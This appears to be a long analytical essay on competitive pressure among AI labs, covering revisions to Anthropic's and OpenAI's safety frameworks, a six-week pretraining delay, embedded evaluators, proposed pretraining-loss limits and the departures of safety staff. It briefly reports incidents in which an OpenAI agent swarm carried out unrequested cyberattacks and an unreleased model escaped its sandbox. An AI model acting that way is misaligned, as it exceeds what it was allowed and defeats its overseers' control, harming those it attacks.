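Anthropic gradually gave more weight to what its rivals did. Under the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it might lower its safeguards if another lab had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act, according to the clause quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Yet version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

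OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

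These conditions are stricter than the criticism suggests, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Once a rival has released something dangerous, OpenAI can also argue much more easily that one more dangerous model adds little risk, which is the excuse from the two-lab example.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy as version 3.0. It argued that if one lab paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". But it now separated the measures it would take regardless of its rivals from those it thought the whole industry should take, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" when describing the industry-wide measures.

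In Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, which gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's argument. But Gan assumes that every lab devotes the same share of its computing power to safety, while Anthropic's argument is about rivals who care less about safety. The argument therefore depends on whether the labs that would overtake Anthropic are much more dangerous than Anthropic.

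In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard a rival has found, if the cost is similar, though not necessarily to delay while it does so.

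| Version | When Anthropic would delay | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | Its safeguards aren't ready for the model's level of danger | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2 (October 2024) | The same | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It has a clear lead, or its close rivals all have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead |
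| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead, but may choose to |

The appendix's two promises to delay are weakest when several labs are nearly level, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and if even one close competitor is careless, or just secretive about its safeguards, neither promise applies.

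Anthropic added the line about other cases in April 2026 and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. An outsider could not tell whether the company had kept a promise to "strongly consider" something.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also redefined "highly capable" models, the only ones to which both promises to delay apply, and this change may turn out to be more important. In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model counted if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic specified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. It said it wanted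 to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, where AI does a growing share of the work to build better AI, and had found this difficult to define. But under the new definition, AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before either promise took effect.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the old promises had begun to do harm. Reaching a higher danger level would have triggered extremely expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached it. He also thinks nobody knows enough to write good binding commitments years ahead, and that some of the security measures people expected are currently impossible. He had hoped voluntary policies would lead to strong regulation, but he now thinks this is unlikely.

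His point about incentives is good. Employees who know that an alarming test result could stop the company for years will look hard for a reassuring interpretation. But any binding safety promise creates that temptation, and a lab could address it by letting outsiders judge the tests instead of giving up the pause.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the revision at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. It also introduced a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which explain why it is going ahead with its models and cover some it uses only internally.

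Williams and Freund still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report never will, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. They also say that if no lab can be careful alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, is harsher. He agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later, but he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz sees a pattern, because many people had also believed Anthropic would never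 advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, and nobody has shown that it trained a model the old rules would have forbidden. It withdrew the promise before it could be held to it. Rivals have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that can be withdrawn this way. In judging whether labs are racing, Anthropic's stated reason matters more than whether "broken" is the right word. If labs are racing, we would expect them to weaken their promises once keeping them would mean losing ground to a rival, and Anthropic gave almost exactly that explanation. This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, but a finding of recklessness would also require a particular dangerous decision.

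### After the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks without being asked to, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, and in September Altman raised with his staff the idea of a joint pause. No written policy had brought about such a pause. But OpenAI paused after an accident, when continuing would have been hard to defend and when it was short of computing capacity.

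The Hugging Face incident also changed Amodei's view of the right speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He said similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He also worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

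Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't scheme or act for long on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn from how today's models misbehave, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation for his change of mind, although a pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to prepare.

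He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common limits among labs in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

### Inspectors and the race to the top

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. They can check whether the company follows its own safety rules, examine its training process as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

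In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic's example may not be the main reason for the agreements, since the White House has called for similar steps and OpenAI had to account for an incident of its own.

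Still, this is what the race to the top should look like. Amodei says it works through the competition for staff, but also because other companies adopt published safety techniques and because detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. The phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He thinks the approach works even for a lab that is behind, though less powerfully.

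The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that labs copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 others. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then made parts of the idea compulsory. But a lab's example can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic's weaker policy as an excuse to drop their own promises, without adding the reports and goals that came with it.

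### Six weeks without training

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary.

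Anthropic had in effect done what it promised in 2023, though it dropped the promise in February. It decided that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next generation of models and held back training until they were. But unlike under the 2023 promise, it chose the standard itself, after the fact, and could have chosen a lower one.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. But better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from thieves and competitors, so even a company that cared only about profit would have accepted some delay for it.

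Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets such periods at 60 to 90 days, to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports these median delays from its model:

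| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that the waiting periods last throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay in pretraining, by contrast, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can presumably use what its researchers have learned in the meantime.

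The estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development, and they measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. But the model shows that a delay can be expensive for a company without slowing AI down much.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an agreement with China. Mowshowitz also complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will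 turn out well if everyone does their job.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended time and gave up something important to do so. A six-week pause is a borderline case.

### Could labs agree on a limit?

A week before Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on common limits and not cross them until they understand their models better. One requirement might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, and OpenAI published its own loss figures for the first time.

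Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large amount of text. When *p* is 0.9, −ln *p* is about 0.11, and when *p* is 0.1, it is about 2.3. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

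*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself can't be lower than 1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, but he can't say what they will be. This measure is attractive because it might warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas a test for help with biological weapons can find only that danger.

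Loss per token is awkward as a shared limit, though, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model splits a 1,000-word passage into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 1,040 in total. Another lab's model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,600 tokens, so its loss is 1,040 ÷ 1,600 = 0.65 per token. The second lab would then seem to have crossed a limit that the first is far from reaching.

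*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a crude limit first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that one can correct for this, and they are right, since dividing by words gives both labs in the example the same score of 1.04. Still, it isn't a good sign if competitors have to ask for a fair measure.

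Other objections are harder to answer. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on the same post, argues that a lab could make its model slightly worse at predicting text without losing any ability the lab cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to cheat, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone can't be enough. Labs could keep improving a model through reinforcement learning after pretraining had stopped. They would also keep discovering better methods, so progress could jump as soon as the limit ended. Stein-Perlman and Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power labs use for AI research.

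Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start, so OpenAI hasn't yet given up any progress by proposing it.

### What did these steps cost?

| Step | Cost to the lab | Can outsiders check it? | Does it survive a rival's refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Lost training time, after an accident | Hardly, when it happened | Yes, OpenAI paused alone |
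| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy, and the risk of embarrassing reports | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Six weeks or more of a lead of a few months | Only with help from the evaluators | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each leading model in research | Only with help from the evaluators | Probably, but it is an experiment |
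| OpenAI's loss figures | Rivals learn about its progress | Partly | Yes |
| Common limits on loss | Possibly large, but nobody has set one | Not without an agreed test | No |

The labs have taken the less demanding steps alone and made the more demanding ones depend on what others do. One would expect this from a company that wanted to be safer but was afraid of losing. A company that mainly wanted a good reputation would also choose undemanding, visible measures, so embedded evaluators are probably the most useful item in the table. They make the other steps easier to check, and a lab that meant to cheat wouldn't want them there.

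The training delay is the best evidence against the claim that labs are racing. Anthropic gave up time even though no accident, law or agreement forced it to, which refutes the extreme view that a lab under competition will never sacrifice anything for safety. The delay doesn't show that Anthropic has left the race, because a lab can slow down for a time and still be racing, and Amodei himself wants laws to slow everybody. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic extended the delay after a rival had overtaken it.

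A Marxist who calls the delay "development fettering" would have to show that a different owner would have trained the model sooner and at least as safely. That looks difficult, because a public laboratory worried about the theft of its weights would have the same reason to wait.

The failure to agree on common limits is a better example. The labs' leaders say they want to slow down together, but each lab owns its own models and secrets and fears the others. Amodei adds that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If safety research later holds up the use of AI because private owners couldn't cooperate on it, the relations of production will quite literally have held back the productive forces. But a government could remove that obstacle without taking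 over the labs, by regulating them or allowing them to cooperate. It would still face competition from China, which changing the owners of American labs wouldn't end.

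## What do the departures of safety staff show?

Lab employees know things that outsiders can't learn from release dates or published policies, such as whether a safety team got the chips its managers had promised. Several people who left OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they saw. But few employees quit, and fewer do so publicly, so the most useful accounts are those that colleagues could confirm or deny.

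### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI that is smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In May 2024 they announced within days of each other that they were leaving, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other teams.

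Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

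Leike also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised 20 per cent. The team depended on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted for the board's short-lived dismissal of Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean the shortage wasn't simply a punishment for that vote.

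The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team got 5 of them each year, and OpenAI's total doubled every year, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise.

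Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share of computing power at 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That fits the narrowest reading of the promise only if much more computing power was still to come, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power and then withheld it.

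This is some of the best evidence from any departure, because several people confirmed it and it doesn't depend on Leike's motives. It shows that OpenAI neglected research it had called vital. It is weaker evidence of racing, since Kahn's sources don't say that managers refused to provide the chips to keep up with a rival.

### Paying people to keep quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". At the time, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the ban. It told them they would lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign, and it could take it back if they signed and then broke the agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign.

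After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and would correct its paperwork. Even an unused threat can keep people quiet, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied. Sutskever's kind words are hard to interpret for the same reason.

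In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees, mostly from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and to create an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to protect staff who went public after other methods had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

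That August, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described those who had left as "individually giving up" rather than acting together, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. He also alleged that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

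Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 on better terms. He wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely, though he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

### Anthropic's turn

Until 2026, most public criticism from former staff concerned OpenAI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Landymore's complaint in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter contains no specifics is fair, since Sharma named no model or decision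 and attributed the peril to several crises as well as AI. Sharma explains in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same month because the company was adding advertisements to ChatGPT. She feared that OpenAI would be tempted to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Her complaint was much more specific than Sharma's, but it was about how OpenAI makes money rather than how fast it builds models.

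On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that had over 115 million views by the next day. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

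In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon was more careful. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because people under pressure to race cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore evidence of a motive for recklessness rather than of a reckless act he witnessed.

Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because he would have received his first equity after six. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his post accusing both companies of gambling with human lives was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

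### Why good intentions might make a race worse

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the same time. He had joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he tries to explain how people who sincerely want to make AI safe could end up racing.

Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic chooses altruistic staff, and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. If they believe their lab is more likely than others to do good with powerful AI, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A precaution that might end Anthropic's lead then seems to endanger everyone, so only an exceptionally good argument will persuade them to take it. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then decided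 to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and finally came to favor pushing towards recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic justifies working at the frontier largely on the grounds that it distrusts whoever would lead instead. Its staff would find their own work harder to defend if they thought better of Altman and OpenAI, so they have a reason to keep a low opinion of them, whether or not it is deserved. Zarkesh adds that they also have a personal reason, since altruistic people find it very uncomfortable to think that their work has done harm.

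This matters most when labs try to slow down together. Any agreement on pacing will leave room for judgement, so each lab has to trust that the others are honouring its spirit. Every proposal will also have real flaws, and Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it objects to the flaws or to losing its lead. Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI publishing its loss figures. He calls this a true olive branch, but concedes that a limit based on those figures might suit OpenAI.

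Zarkesh in effect describes a lab that becomes more hostile to its rivals because it is racing them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is a fixed number that measures how much a team minds losing. If racing raises enmity, the danger can be self-reinforcing. In the earlier two-lab example, contempt that raised a lab's enmity from 0.2 to 0.6 would make it cut corners even against a careful rival, with no change in the technology.

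In Anthropic's defense, a convenient belief can still be true, and OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team gave Anthropic ample reason for distrust. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, quotes Zarkesh as saying he understands the history behind Anthropic's attitude. He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for letting in outside evaluators and delaying its next pretraining run, which put some of its lead at risk.

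Zarkesh's reasoning can also apply to him. Someone who has quit a well-paid job wants to believe quitting was right. He says hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic strengthened his doubts, but many of those conversations were with employees of other labs, who have their own reasons to think Anthropic is too suspicious.

Still, Kokotajlo described the same mechanism at OpenAI two years earlier. He told Goldman it was unsurprising that companies decide their winning would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Coxon, too, thought Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Three former employees of two competing labs have noticed much the same way of thinking, though that is a small sample.

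If they are right, this weakens the race to the top, because labs are less likely to copy a competitor that treats them as villains. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complained that Amodei had devoted only one sentence to OpenAI's disclosure, and he urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

### Who leaves, and who speaks?

| Left | Person and work | Stated reason | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
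| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance at OpenAI | Lost trust in its leaders | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist at OpenAI | Made no complaint about safety | Founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, Superalignment at OpenAI | Products came before safety | Joined Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, readiness for AGI at OpenAI | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Worked on AI policy outside the labs |
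| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, safeguards at Anthropic | Found it hard to act on values | Planned a period of quiet |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, research at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | – |
| Late summer 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh, research infrastructure at Anthropic | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better | Published a letter to former colleagues |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, pretraining at Anthropic | Labs are racing and gambling with lives | Left the industry |

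These eight people are a tiny part of the two companies' staff, and nobody has published the share of leavers who cite safety concerns. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff for two years and OpenAI 67 per cent. Zarkesh also says that few people leave Anthropic. If Kokotajlo's count is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers in well under a year, far faster than it lost staff in general. That suggests something was wrong with safety work in particular, though some of those researchers may have had better offers.

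Nobody knows whether public resignations overstate or understate discontent among safety staff. People who leave content seldom write open letters, so the public record exaggerates discontent. But it also misses critics, because employees who stay may keep quiet to protect their salaries and equity, and OpenAI's old agreements silenced some of those who left.

It matters more what each witness was in a position to know. Leike saw the shortage of chips firsthand because he ran the team that went short. Neither Coxon, who trained models, nor Zarkesh, who built research tools, was a safety researcher, so they know more about the pace of work than about the quality of the safety tests. Grievance or self-interest could also colour some accounts. Leike had lost a long argument with his managers, and he soon joined a competitor that benefited from OpenAI seeming careless. Kokotajlo now runs a group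 whose forecasts depend on AI being dangerous.

Several departures added competitors to the race. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Sutskever started another lab. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, an additional team makes every team less careful. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Coxon avoided adding a competitor by leaving AI altogether, but he also gave up any say in how the labs behave.

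### What the people who stayed admit

Coxon's post had more force because two senior colleagues agreed with parts of it while keeping their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

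Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees worry about extinction more than junior ones do. He says the companies carry on because they need to make money and don't trust their rivals to be as careful. He thinks researchers have methods that can nudge AI towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align it.

Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about something that has never happened. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that many serious researchers put the chance far lower, some near zero. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. Critics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun told reporters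 in 2024 that AGI was decades away. That forecast now looks wrong, but they could still be right that the danger is exaggerated.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so what the labs' staff believe matters as much to the charge as whether they are right. Hubinger's admission is much more specific than the leaders' signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, because he describes the state of his own company's work. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation itself. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes.

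So senior staff know about the risk, and Marks attributes the companies' persistence partly to competition. Whether a particular decision was reckless also depends on whether it lacked reasonable precautions and whether anything justified it. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence, which Anthropic hasn't built, so his words don't prove that releasing any existing model was reckless. They are stronger evidence that it is reckless to keep building towards superintelligence without a plan. Anthropic's defence is that a less careful lab would otherwise build it first, but Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a motive to believe that.

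Anthropic hadn't issued a corporate reply to Coxon when The Next Web wrote about him. Not long before, it had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

### A letter that the bosses signed

The largest statement by lab employees came from people who had not resigned. On 28 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident became public, staff at several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

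The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement was clearly not a revolt against management, since Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

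Sceptics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the products are, or to encourage rules that would keep out smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He is probably right about his colleagues, but they risked little by signing, because the letter required nothing from their employers, who supported it. The letter is therefore much weaker evidence of what employees would give up for safety than Coxon's lost equity is. It is better evidence that people at rival labs share a fear of going too fast and think no company can safely slow down alone.

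### Too fast, or held back?

None of the eight people in the table complained that private ownership was making AI advance too slowly. Leike, Coxon and Zarkesh all thought companies were putting capability or products ahead of safety, the opposite of what ordinary development fettering would predict.

Leike's complaint fits the narrower idea that haste itself can hold AI back, because OpenAI gave other work the chips that his safety research needed. His team still published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that it lacked the computing power to try its more ambitious ideas. Kokotajlo's and Brundage's remarks about publishing suggest that a company may also keep useful knowledge about risk from outsiders.

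To blame OpenAI's ownership, a Marxist would need to show that another owner would have given the team more computing power. No university had nearly as many chips as OpenAI, so a small share of OpenAI's may have given the team more computing power than a large share of a university's. Leike went to another private company to continue this kind of research, so competition for talented staff repaired some of the damage that competition for customers may have done.

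The departures better fit a different Marxist complaint, that workers under capitalism don't control what they make or what becomes of it. Leike wanted more say over OpenAI's work as well as more chips, according to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own to build such powerful systems, and that he urged researchers to take "this moment to call for different conditions". That sounds more like a call to bargain collectively than to resign one at a time, which lets managers replace those who leave.

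Staff at different companies have acted together on a matter of principle at least once. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter against government pressure to loosen limits on military AI, which Anthropic had already resisted. They wrote that officials' strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The same tactic could help with safety, because staff know what their own labs are doing, and labs that cut corners out of distrust need to know this about their rivals.

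But lab researchers are unusual workers. Many own equity that will be worth more if their company wins, so they partly share its owners' interests. OpenAI's employees also showed their collective power in November 2023, when they rebelled against the board and helped bring Altman back. By most accounts, the Superalignment team then found it even harder to get chips.

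## What changed when labs moved away from nonprofit control?

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff defied the board of a charity. Shareholders had not elected the directors, whose legal duty was to the charity's mission. If legal form alone could make a lab put safety before profit, it should have done so at OpenAI.

### A charity with a business inside it

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which could accept donations but couldn't sell shares. Training large models soon cost more than donors were likely to give. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

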